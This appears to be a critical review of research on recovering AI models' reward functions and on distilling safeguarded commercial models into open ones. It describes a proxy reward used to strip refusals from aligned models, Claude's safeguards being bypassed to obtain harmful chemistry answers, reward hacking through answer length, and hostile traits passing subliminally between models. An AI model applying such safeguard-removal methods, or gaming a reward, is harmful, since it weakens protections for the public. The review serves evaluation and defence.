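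GPT-5.1 answered 2,000 prompts twice, once under instructions for an adult audience and once under stricter instructions for children. The reward scores each answer on eight features: its helpfulness and harmlessness, as rated by another model, Gemma 3 27B; its length; and five numbers that describe its topic. The method therefore recovers the style that the instructions specified, as measured by those eight features. It does not show which requests OpenAI trained GPT-5.1 to refuse, or why.

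Choosing among finished answers with this reward helped only modestly, as the previous section described, but training on it helped more. Wiliński and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and had a judge model compare each trained version with the original. The version fine-tuned on GPT-5.1's answers won 79.0% of the comparisons that were not ties, and further training on the recovered reward raised this to 85.8%. So GPT-5.1's answers contained something useful that direct imitation had missed.

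It is less certain how much of the benefit came from GPT-5.1. As a control, the researchers trained the same model to maximise the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, with no reward learned from demonstrations. This did as well as the recovered reward when training began from the original Qwen model (72.4% against 72.1%), but much worse when it began from the fine-tuned version (73.8% against 85.8%). With a fine-tuned Gemma model, the control did much better than the recovered reward (75.9% against 61.8%). So in two of the three comparisons, training on the helper model's ratings worked at least as well as training on the reward inferred from GPT-5.1.

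The same study gives a clear example of the difference between recovering a preference and using it. GPT-5.1's demonstrations were often longer than the small model's answers, so the reward included a bonus for length, which described the data fairly. When the researchers kept the reward fixed and trained a fine-tuned Qwen model on it, average answers grew from 574 tokens (words or word pieces) to 1,480, whereas the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the reward, which was meant to measure resemblance to GPT-5.1, ranked a real demonstration above one of the model's answers only about 8% of the time. The model's win rate against the original fell to 58.1%.

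Two changes each fixed the problem. Refitting the reward during training, so that it kept up with the model's changing answers, produced the 85.8% already mentioned. Leaving length out of the features gave 83.7%, even with a fixed reward. A person could spot the fault because the reward had a labelled coefficient for length. Most recovered rewards rest on thousands of unlabelled numbers inside a neural network, where a similar fault would be much harder to see.

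### A proxy for refusal

Qian and colleagues studied safety rather than style. They collected the answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, gives to harmful requests, and fitted a proxy reward that scores these answers higher than those of a less guarded model. They then used the proxy to push aligned models towards answers that it scored as unsafe. They tested the same proxy on the Llama model, six other open models and two commercial ones.

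They offer three signs that the proxy captures the preference behind the refusals. As fitting went on, a second model being trained on the proxy produced less harmful text. That model also kept refusing when they slightly changed its weights. The proxy's scores also formed two distinct groups, high for safe answers and low for harmful ones. Any competent detector of harmful text would show the third sign, and training a model against such a detector could well produce the first two. None of the three involves comparing the proxy with the reward Meta used, and Joselowitz and colleagues' figures show how much agreement about what is harmful can differ from agreement with a particular reward.

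The proxy's effect on other models is stronger evidence. The table shows results for AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The second column gives the percentage of answers that contain none of the usual refusal phrases. The third gives the average severity, as rated by a judge model from 1 to 5.

| Model tested | Answers with no refusal phrase | Average severity | Most that could score 4 or 5 |
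|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the source) | 85.2% | 3.01 | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 86.2% | 2.29 | 43% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75.2% | 2.94 | 65% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 67.7% | 1.46 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48.5% | 1.24 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.3% | 1.49 | 16% |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.2% | 1.55 | 18% |
| Gemma2-27B-Instruct | 26.5% | 1.15 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 18.7% | 1.21 | 7% |

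The last column is calculated from the one before it. An answer scores 1 if the model declines, 2 if it gives a warning or only general information, and 4 or more if it contains explicitly prohibited content. The lowest possible average is therefore 1, and each answer that scores 4 or more is at least 3 points above that minimum. An average of 1.24 means that at most 8% of answers (0.24 / 3) scored 4 or more. The share is probably lower, because answers that scored 2 or 3 also account for some of the 0.24.

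### Counting refusals by keyword

The gap between the two measures is large. Qwen2.5-14B dropped its refusal phrases for nearly half of the requests, yet at most 8 in 100 of its answers could have contained anything explicitly prohibited. Qian and colleagues call the proxy's effect universal and say that it induces "substantively harmful content". That description fits the source model, but their own judge's scores contradict it for most of the others.

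A keyword count treats an attack as successful whenever the answer contains none of a list of refusal phrases. A model can avoid those phrases and still decline in other words, change the subject, lecture the user or write nonsense. The count also doesn't measure whether the answer would help anyone. For example, one answer that the paper presents as a successful attack responds to a request for criminal instructions by first advising the reader to identify their goals.

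Results for other methods in the same experiments show that the keyword count can be a poor measure of harm. An older attack that adds strings of odd characters to the prompt got 75.6% of the source model's answers past the keyword test, but their average severity was only 1.68. Another method tied with Qian and colleagues' at 85.2%, with a severity of 2.64 against their 3.01. Judging by severity, Qian and colleagues' method seems to have done more harm, though the difference is modest and depends on the ratings of one judge model.

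The tables also lack a control showing how each model answers the same requests without the attack. Some models may sometimes answer a borderline request anyway, or decline it in unusual words, and the keyword count would record either as a success. This baseline could explain much of the result for a model whose average severity under attack is 1.15. It probably explains little for the source model, since an aligned model would be unlikely to score 3.01 in normal use.

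HarmBench, a second collection of requests, gives broadly similar results, except for one strange entry. GPT-4o has an average severity of 2.39, although only 15.5% of its answers lack a refusal phrase. If refusals score 1, the average could not exceed 1.62 even if every other answer scored 5. The average may leave out refusals, or it may have been swapped with the separate toxicity score in the next column, 1.29, which would fit much better. Until this is resolved, 2.39 is not good evidence that GPT-4o gave seriously harmful answers.

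### Whether behaviour alone is enough

Qian and colleagues say they recover the proxy "solely from the aligned model's behavior". This is accurate about what they took from the source model, since the fitting stage used only text the model had written, and not its weights, internal activity or token probabilities. A customer with output-only access could collect the same kind of material, as long as the provider did not notice and object to a long series of harmful requests.

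The proxy depended on more than the text, however. In the main experiment, the less guarded model was Llama-3.1-8B, the source's own base model, and customers of a closed model have no base model to compare against. The features came from a third model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small relative of the source that Meta had also trained for safety. The researchers kept this model frozen and learned only a weight for each feature. The proxy therefore reflects both the source's answers and what Meta had already taught a related model about harmful requests.

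Using the proxy took more access than fitting it. Every test in the table relied on the tested model's token probabilities. Anyone who downloads an open model can read these, but Qian and colleagues could test the two commercial models only because OpenAI's API returned some of the probabilities. The proxy cannot be used in this way on a service that returns only text, so withholding the probabilities is a fairly obvious defence for providers to consider. The title's claim therefore holds only for the theft. Someone with output-only access could perhaps build the proxy, but could not use it against that same service as the researchers did against GPT-4o.

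Qian and colleagues fitted their proxy to Llama's answers and then tried it on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. Their commercial results therefore measure transfer from one company's model to another's, not the extraction of a reward from a closed model. Whether a proxy fitted to GPT-4o's own answers would work better on GPT-4o remains untested. Both GPT models were old by the time of the paper, and GPT-4o, the newer one, held up far better.

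The source model and its 70-billion-parameter relative dropped their refusal phrases most often, but both are open, so anyone can remove their refusals without a proxy. GPT-4o is the closest of the tested models to a well-guarded closed model, and at most 7% of its AdvBench answers could have been seriously harmful.

### What the helper model already knew

A simpler method helps show how much the proxy depended on the source. The researchers trained an ordinary classifier to tell the source model's answers from those of the less guarded model, using the same features from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They left out the rest of the inverse reinforcement learning procedure, in which a second model keeps changing its answers to score better and so exposes weaknesses in the proxy.

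On AdvBench, the simple classifier got 74.8% of the source model's answers past the keyword test, compared with 85.2% for the full method. The gap in severity was wider. The classifier scored 1.59 and the full method 3.01, so the classifier achieved only about 30% of the full method's rise above the minimum score of 1. On HarmBench, the classifier reached 76.0% with a severity of 2.63, compared with 86.0% and 3.22 for the full method, and achieved almost three-quarters of the rise. The full method clearly adds something, but it is hard to say how much because the severity results differ so widely between the two benchmarks.

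Qian and colleagues think the simple classifier fails because it is never trained on the borderline answers that the full procedure generates. This is plausible, and PARED's trouble with length supports it, since there too a reward fitted once to a fixed set of answers failed under optimization pressure. But it explains only why one way of fitting beats another, not how much of the fitted preference was specific to the source model.

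In a different variant, the researchers fitted a second proxy to the answers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from another company, and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the less guarded model for comparison. They then tested this proxy on the Llama model. It scored 83.2% with a severity of 2.94, almost the same as the 85.2% and 3.01 of the proxy fitted to Llama's own answers, so it made hardly any difference which model's preference they recovered.

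Qian and colleagues take this as evidence that safety training gives models from different companies common features, which a proxy can learn from any of them. They may be right, since most companies train their models to refuse many of the same things. The variant also shows that the method does not need the source's own base model, which is a strength. But both proxies took their features from the same small Llama model. If that model already represents the difference between a refusal and a harmful answer, almost any set of refusals would be enough to locate it. This matters to providers because, if the small model supplied most of the knowledge, the source model's answers revealed little that outsiders could not already download for free.

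Results with proxies from differently trained models do not settle the matter either. Qian and colleagues fitted one proxy to a model aligned directly on preference comparisons, and another to a model trained with rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct. On the Llama model, the second proxy produced noticeably less toxic text than the original proxy, and they suggest that this kind of training leaves a fainter signal. But on Qwen2.5-14B it produced slightly more toxic text than the original, although a fainter signal should have reduced toxicity on both models.

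Two further experiments would help separate the explanations. Researchers could replace the small safety-trained model with its base version, which is also public, and see how much of the effect remains. They could also keep the small model and fit a proxy to ordinary labelled examples of safe and harmful text, without using any answers from the source. If that proxy worked as well as the one in the table, the source's outputs would have contributed almost nothing.

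## Experiments that train open models on permitted answers

Researchers studying ability also have to establish how much the source model's outputs contributed. An open model that improves after training on a closed model's answers might have improved just as much from the same amount of freely available text. Kaunismaa and colleagues compared the two kinds of training data in a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

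Researchers took open models whose refusals other people had already removed, trained them on harmless answers from a safeguarded model, and scored them on eight tasks concerning chemical weapons. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt had found in *Adversaries can misuse combinations of safe models* (2025) that people can combine a safeguarded model with an open one to complete harmful tasks that neither completes alone. In the newer experiments, the open models needed the stronger, safeguarded model only during training, so they would have kept what they learned even if the provider had later closed the researchers' account.

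### Performance gap recovered

The researchers express their results as the performance gap recovered. Let W be the weak model's score before training, F its score after training, and S the strong model's score. Then

performance gap recovered = (F − W) / (S − W)

If the weak model scores 2, the strong model scores 5, and training raises the weak model to 3.2, the result is 1.2/3 = 0.4, or 40%. The result is 0% if training leaves the weak model's score unchanged and 100% if the weak model catches up completely. It is negative if training lowers the weak model's score, and above 100% if the weak model overtakes the strong one.

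Kaunismaa and colleagues calculated this for each task and averaged the results. They left out any task on which the strong model's lead was less than four times its standard error, because dividing by a tiny gap turns noise into enormous percentages. With a gap of 0.1, for example, a chance change of 0.1 would count as full recovery. This exclusion is sensible, but it limits the average to tasks on which the strong model was clearly ahead.

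The strong model was usually Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its safeguards bypassed, so the gap is roughly what those safeguards withheld from the user.

The share of a performance gap that training closes does not show how well either model performs. The same researchers also tested their models on harmless tasks drawn from a journal of expert-checked laboratory procedures, scored from 0 to 8. The open model Llama 3.3 70B, with its refusals removed, scored 0.81 before training and 1.41 after it. Claude scored between 2.6 and 2.9, depending on the run, and the published procedures themselves scored 4.6. Training therefore closed about 30% of the gap to Claude but only 16% of the gap to the published procedures, so the result depends heavily on the choice of comparison. The researchers believe that models find these tasks harder than the weapons tasks, so the 16% figure may not carry over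 to the weapons tasks.

### What the teacher contributed

On the weapons tasks, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap after training on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harmless answers. The smallest of the four students, Llama 3.1 8B, recovered 24.7%, and the other two fell in between. The table shows the results of training Llama 3.3 70B on other material.

| Training material for Llama 3.3 70B | Average gap recovered |
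|---|---|
| Chemistry textbooks | −4.6% |
| The same textbooks, recast as questions and answers | −1.7% |
| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (main experiment) | 38.8% |
| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, least useful field | 7.4% |
| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nearest field | 33.7% |
| Harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.9% |
| Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus | 71.1% |

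The textbooks were one of two baselines. In the other, each open model wrote its own training questions and answers, which tests whether the procedure works without a stronger teacher. On the main measure, both baselines produced either small gains or losses. The model first read the textbooks as continuous text, but recasting them as questions and answers made no real difference, so the format does not seem to explain the textbook result. The −1.7% has a standard error of 2.7 points, so it is indistinguishable from zero.

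The self-written baseline is fairly convincing evidence that the teacher's answers mattered, but the textbook baseline supports less than the paper claims. Kaunismaa and colleagues conclude that publicly available data is not sufficient, and that frontier models may be uniquely able to produce this effect. However, their textbooks range from high-school to undergraduate level, whereas the teacher wrote detailed procedures in the same style as the answers under test. A fairer control would use public text of the same kind and level as the teacher's answers. Without that control, the experiment shows only that Claude's answers are better training data than textbooks.

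The design separates willingness from ability well. All the students complied with harmful requests before training, so they had little room to improve by refusing less. It is also unlikely that training merely repaired damage that removing the refusals may have done. On the harmless journal tasks, Llama scored 0.87 with its refusals intact and 0.81 without them, a difference not much larger than the measurement error. Training on Claude's answers added 0.60, so repair could explain about a tenth of the gain. Since nobody would expect a model to refuse these tasks, the rest must be some kind of ability.

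### New knowledge or better use of old knowledge

It is harder to tell whether a student learns new facts or learns to use facts it already had, for instance by writing out every step instead of giving a vague summary.

Some evidence for the second comes from an experiment without any training. The researchers put some of the teacher's harmless questions and answers in Llama's prompt as examples, and this alone recovered up to 17.5% of the gap. Adding more examples did not steadily improve the result. A few dozen worked examples cannot teach much chemistry, but they show how detailed a good answer is. The result is only loosely comparable with the 38.8%, because the two experiments selected and produced the answers differently. Even so, a fair part of the effect may come from better use of what was already in the weights.

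The researchers also looked directly for new facts. For four of the tasks, they checked how often the model's answers contained a correct overall plan, using 40 answers per task before training and 40 after. On one task the share rose from 0% to 11%, which they call a "concerning finding" because the training data was harmless. On another it fell from 23% to 0%, and on the other two it hardly changed. The average across the four tasks fell from 35% to 32%.

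With only 40 answers, a rise from none to about four could easily be chance. A model that gives a correct plan 5% of the time would produce none in 40 attempts about one time in eight. The drop from about nine correct plans to none is much less likely to be chance, so these figures are better evidence that training removed knowledge than that it added any. When the researchers supplied the correct plan in the prompt, the trained model generally used it at least as well as the untrained one, which again suggests that the students mainly got better at working out the details.

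If most of the improvement comes from knowledge that an open model already has, a company that tests the model only as released will underestimate what users can get from it. Before publishing the weights, the company would have to train a copy in a similar way and test that copy.

### Newer teachers

Such a test can also go out of date. With Claude 4 Opus as the teacher, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 71.1% of the gap, and the figure rose with each successive teacher release in both the Anthropic and the OpenAI model families, even though Llama's original weights stayed the same. Llama's developer could have measured the effect carefully on release day and still been wrong a year later, because other companies had released better teachers.

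Kaunismaa and colleagues kept the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong model in the formula, so the 71.1% measures how much of the gap to that model the student recovered, not the gap to its new teacher. In the worked example, the student would score 4.13. If the new teacher scored 7, the student would have recovered only 43% of the gap to it.

The average also includes one task on which the student far outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet and recovered about 180%. If the average covers all eight tasks, the other seven averaged about 56%.

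The student's absolute ability matters more for judging danger than its distance from the teacher. Kaunismaa and colleagues point out that if a frontier model far exceeds a dangerous level of ability, a student that recovers only part of the gap could pass that level too. This seems right, and it's the main reason to take the trend seriously. But the percentages are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, because Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both date from 2024 and the best open models have improved a great deal since. A stronger student starts with a smaller gap, and it may already show most of the ability that the teacher's answers could bring out.

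### What limits the effect

The gain depended heavily on the subject of the training data. The researchers trained copies of Llama on harmless answers from six fields, some closer to the target field than others. Training on the closest field recovered 33.7% of the gap, while training on the least effective one recovered 7.4%. The answers in all six fields were similar in length and format, so copying the teacher's style cannot account for most of the effect.

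The results did not exactly match how closely the subjects were related. One of the eight tasks belonged mainly to a different science, so training on that science looked more useful for chemical weapons than it was. Several tasks also depended partly on general skills that many sciences share. With only eight tasks, such details can move an average by several points.

Kaunismaa and colleagues find the steep drop somewhat promising for defenders, because a provider would need to restrict only a narrow band of harmless content. But the people who need that content are largely the same legitimate users who would lose most under Glukhov and colleagues' limit on leakage.

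To estimate how much the safeguards help, the researchers also trained Llama on openly harmful answers, which they got from Claude 3.5 Sonnet by bypassing its safeguards. They removed anything that mentioned the substances in the eight tasks. This training recovered 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for harmless answers compiled in the same way, so restricting the training data to permitted answers cut the gain by about a third. The bypass does not seem to have made Claude's answers worse, since Claude scored 2.85 with it and 2.75 without it on the harmless journal tasks.

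That one-third figure applies only to someone who has already decided to train an open model, perhaps to work where no provider can watch. Without safeguards, most people would have no reason to train one, since they could give the eight tasks to Claude itself, whose answers score 100% by definition. Against that baseline, safeguards make considerably more difference than the paper's comparison suggests.

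A separate layer of classifiers did not remove the effect either. Training on answers from a classifier-guarded teacher recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for answers from an unguarded teacher.

### How far the scores can be trusted

Nobody tested the answers in a laboratory, and no novice tried to follow them. The percentages measure how good the written instructions look to another language model acting as a judge.

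Kaunismaa and colleagues used two scoring methods. The older one counts how many expected technical terms appear in an answer. By this measure Llama 3.3 70B recovered 61.5% of the gap, but the method has much the same weakness as counting refusal phrases. When the researchers planted mistakes in good answers, it caught only 10.5% of the mistakes. Expert-checked journal procedures and untrained Llama's attempts each contained roughly 40% of the expected terms, while Claude's answers contained 82%. The method therefore gave higher scores to answers that resembled Claude's, whether or not they were right.

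The researchers' preferred method, anchored comparison, produced all the other percentages in this section. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares each part of an answer with reference answers from strong models and marks it for accuracy, detail and coherence. This method did give the journal procedures the highest scores. When chemistry experts compared 120 pairs of answers, the judge matched their choice 88% of the time, and the term count matched it 75% of the time. Always picking the longer answer would have matched it 72% of the time.

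The 88% figure supports the main finding less than it seems to. The finding depends on the comparison between untrained Llama and the trained version, but only 18 of the 120 pairs made that comparison. Another 58 compared Claude with a version of Llama, a larger difference that is presumably easier to spot. The experts also saw only four of the eight tasks, mostly those on which training had helped least, so nobody checked the judge against experts on the tasks that contributed most to the average.

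Anchored comparison caught 50.9% of the planted mistakes, a large improvement on 10.5%, but the researchers stress that one small error can ruin an entire procedure. A judge that misses half the errors will often credit precise details that are wrong. If students pick up their teacher's precision faster than its accuracy, their scores will be too high. But the judge must also miss some of Claude's errors, which raises the strong model's score and makes the gap look wider. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

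Answer length could also have inflated the result, because longer answers scored better under both methods. The researchers estimated that a student that merely doubled its answers from 4,000 characters to 8,000, about Claude's usual length on the task in question, might appear to recover 44% of the gap, more than the headline 38.8%. They therefore steered all the models towards a common length and discarded answers that strayed too far from it, which makes the headline figure much more credible.

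They did not apply these controls when they varied the amount of training data. More data usually helped, although some tasks levelled off early while others improved throughout. Longer answers may account for some of that improvement, so the claim that an adversary can gain more just by paying for more data is less well supported than the other results.

The experiments give good evidence that a safeguarded model's harmless answers can improve an open model's written answers to harmful questions in a nearby field, and they roughly measure the improvement on one scale. Estimating how much this changes someone's chance of succeeding in the real world would require information about materials, equipment and practical skill, which the experiments didn't measure.

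### Reasoning traces and cyber skills

In their conference slides, Kaunismaa and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effect extends to very different fields, such as those that depend more on factual knowledge. Cybersecurity also differs from chemistry in that much of the work is writing and testing code, and an evaluator can often check automatically whether an attempt succeeded.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an internal study. OpenAI's customers use its models for programming and for defending computer systems. The company is concerned that a second model trained on many of these harmless outputs may learn skills that also apply to attacks. It tested how much more of this ability the second model gains if it sees the exact reasoning traces of OpenAI's model, which are normally hidden.

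The researchers started every training run from the same pretrained student model. They trained one version on what a customer would normally see: the teacher's final answers, summaries of its reasoning, and its exchanges with software tools. They trained the other on the teacher's exact traces. Because the starting weights and the kind of work were the same, a difference between the two versions can reasonably be attributed to the traces.

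OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student with the exact traces usually did better after the first round of fine-tuning. After further training, that student did better only when both could use the largest amount of computing tested, and the other student did better when they had less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that the further training was reinforcement learning and that the computing was what a model may use while answering. It reports that the advantage persisted at higher computing budgets but omits that the other student did better at lower ones. Neither outlet gives the size of the differences.

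OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning traces can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The first result supports this, but the second supports it only in part, possibly because reinforcement learning lets a student develop its own way of reasoning through trial and error and so rely less on the teacher's. The second result is probably more relevant, because a well-funded group that had collected the data would be unlikely to stop after one round of fine-tuning. But such a group might also pay for the largest computing budget, where the traces did help. OpenAI, which ran the study, also has commercial reasons to hide its models' reasoning, whatever the effect on safety.

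The comparison also does not show how much the students learned from the visible material. Both were trained on it, so the difference between them shows only what the traces add. To measure the effect of the visible material, OpenAI would need a third student with the same further training but no outputs from the teacher, much like the self-written baseline in the chemistry experiments. If the visible outputs provide most of the benefit, hiding the traces protects only the remainder. The chemistry results make this a real possibility, since those students learned from ordinary answers alone.

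### Whether students inherit refusals and other traits

OpenAI warns that a student can acquire a teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Refusals can fail to carry over because a student learns to imitate the answers in its training data, and a collection of permitted answers contains few or no refusals. The students in the chemistry experiments started without refusals and do not seem to have picked them up from Claude, because they scored better on the eight tasks after training, and a model that had begun to decline those tasks would have scored worse. Anyone who wanted the student to refuse would have to include refusals in the data or add safety training afterwards.

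Some traits can pass from a teacher model to a student model trained on its outputs, even when those outputs show no trace of them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then trained another copy of the same original model on the sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, this student named the owl about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. They repeated the experiment with a teacher that earlier fine-tuning had made broadly hostile and harmful. Its student gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, even though they had removed numbers with sinister associations from the training data.

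The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, and the trait generally did not pass between models built on different ones. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. If two models start from the same weights, a small enough training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's, on any data, cannot on average move the student away from the teacher in other respects. This argument does not apply to models that start from different weights. The student also has to be trained on the numbers, since showing them to a model in its prompt did not pass on the trait.

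Later work suggests that this kind of transfer is fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced it to a small number of places in the data where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of training largely removed the effect, and even paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

Hidden inheritance is therefore unlikely to be a concern for someone who trains a Llama model on Claude's answers, because Meta and Anthropic trained their base models separately. For the same reason, Anthropic could not count on hidden inheritance to pass its safety training to such a student. Cloud and colleagues studied preferences and harmful tendencies, not refusals, so it is uncertain whether a habit of refusing would pass through unrelated data, even between closely related models.

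Developers who distil one of their own models into another have more cause for concern. DeepSeek, for example, used R1 to improve V3 after building R1 on V3's own base model. If such a teacher had a hidden fault, someone could read through the training data without finding any sign of it.

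## Evidence from large-scale copying of deployed models

DeepSeek owned both R1 and V3, so it was free to train one on the other's answers. In 2026, American AI companies and then the US government accused DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers of training on answers from models they did not own, including Claude and GPT. The alleged copying was on a far larger scale than any of the experiments above, and several of the accused companies publish their models' weights.

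The accusations are that the Chinese companies collected a great many outputs, that the outputs gave their models new abilities, and that the resulting models lack safeguards. A reader can accept one of these claims without accepting the others.

### Anthropic's account

OpenAI raised the subject of large-scale copying of deployed models in a letter to Congress on 12 February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days later, accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

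| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts concentrated on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, ran the smallest campaign, with less than 1% of the exchanges. Its share is still about 150 times the roughly 1,000 examples that were enough to fine-tune a capable student model in the work Bengio and colleagues cite, so even this campaign could have been large enough to be useful for training.

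Some of DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that Claude could serve as the reward model when DeepSeek trained its own model. Qian and colleagues worked hard to infer a proxy reward from a model's refusals, but a customer can often just ask a model how it judges an answer. The grade depends on the customer's rubric and is not the score that Anthropic's own reward model would give, but it is still useful for training and requires only text. A provider could hardly forbid such requests, because honest customers make them too. Kaunismaa and colleagues, for instance, had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade their student models' answers.

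Anthropic says it identified each company "with high confidence" from technical records of the traffic, in some cases with support from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. The MiniMax case is the most informative because Anthropic noticed the traffic before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could compare the timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

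Anthropic wrote that it was publishing the account "to make the evidence available to everyone", but the post contains no logs, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic's attribution. Anthropic competes with the three companies it accuses, and in the same post it uses their campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips. But it made specific charges against named companies, and other providers hold records that could contradict it. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story.

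The total is less certain than the attribution. Some of the traffic came through resellers who also served unrelated customers, and Anthropic does not explain how it separated those customers' traffic when counting. Some of it may also have been ordinary work, since an engineer who asks Claude to fix a program produces an exchange that could serve as training data even if nobody trains on it. Anthropic says distillation has a recognisable pattern of huge numbers of very similar prompts aimed at a few valuable skills. This makes deliberate collection the most likely explanation for most of the traffic, but readers still cannot tell how many of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were collected for training.

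How much of this was improper is also disputed. Fortune (2026) described the charge as a violation of corporate law and asked where standard industry practice begins. In its own post, Anthropic made a narrower charge, alleging a breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions, and called distillation itself a "widely used and legitimate training method".

### The joint advisory

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax again and adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely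 with Chinese government awareness". The advisory also recommends countermeasures for American providers to take.

The advisory makes it more credible that the companies collected outputs on a large scale, because the agencies have sources that Anthropic lacks and describe activity against four American developers. But the agencies may also have relied on the developers' own records, in which case the advisory and Anthropic's post are not independent.

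The details are less convincing. The agencies say that DeepSeek took data from twelve models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Three of the twelve came out too late to have been used for the original R1, which the agencies themselves date to early 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released at the end of September, after the period the agencies give.

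One innocent explanation is that the agencies meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025. Another is that they took a list of every model DeepSeek had queried and attached it to a sentence about R1 and V3. Either would be careless drafting, but would not undermine the charge that DeepSeek collected outputs. However, a list of queried models is evidence only of querying, and the agencies present it as a list of what went into R1 and V3.

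Their list for Moonshot has a similar problem. It includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can run without an account because OpenAI published its weights. That is hard to reconcile with the agencies' complaint that Chinese companies are extracting "restricted proprietary functionalities". The list looks more like a record of the American models Moonshot used, for whatever purpose.

The agencies also infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development. Billions of tokens is a lot for fine-tuning but very little next to the trillions that developers use in pre-training. The scale shows that the companies thought the outputs were worth having, but it is weak evidence of how much their models gained. The agencies also criticize DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million for leaving out the cost of the distilled data. That criticism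 may well be fair, but including the cost would not show how much DeepSeek's models learned from the data.

### From collected outputs to a model's abilities

The chemistry experiments showed that a teacher's permitted answers can improve a student. Showing that they improved a particular commercial model would require retraining its base model in the same way but without the teacher's outputs, then comparing the two models. Only the developer could do this, and a developer accused of copying has little reason to.

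Outsiders have only timing and resemblance as evidence of copying. Resemblance is weak evidence because the web now contains a lot of chatbot-written text, so a model can pick up Claude's phrasing from pre-training even if its developer never queried Claude.

Timing can at least rule out some explanations. The agencies' most specific claim of this kind is that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Z.AI was comparing its latest model with Kimi K3 by the end of August, so Moonshot had less than three months to collect the data, train on it and release the model. That is enough time for fine-tuning, especially if Moonshot moved as fast as MiniMax did, but hardly enough for the data to have shaped Kimi K3's pre-training.

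Kimi K3 is good at attacking software. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluated it together with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In these preliminary tests, CAISI found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, a Z.AI model from June 2026. One test measured whether a model could turn a known vulnerability into a working attack.

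Kimi K3 is unlikely to have learned this by imitating Fable 5's answers about attacks, because Anthropic routes certain cybersecurity requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. If the Fable 5 data contributed, it probably did so through ordinary programming answers. This would be the cybersecurity equivalent of what Kaunismaa and colleagues found in chemistry, and OpenAI raises the same concern in its study of reasoning traces. It is a reasonable guess, but there is no version of Kimi K3 trained without the Fable 5 data to check it against.

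### What GLM-5.3 can do

Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, is a better case to examine because several groups have tested it and Z.AI has explained how it improved. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 14 August 2026) reported that Z.AI considered the model so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards.

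CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities, published on 17 September, judged it the most capable open-weight model in this field. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own analysis of the model, quotes this finding. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its longer estimate on an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. UK AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months for the earlier GLM-5.2. These estimates are fairly close, given that they rest on different tests.

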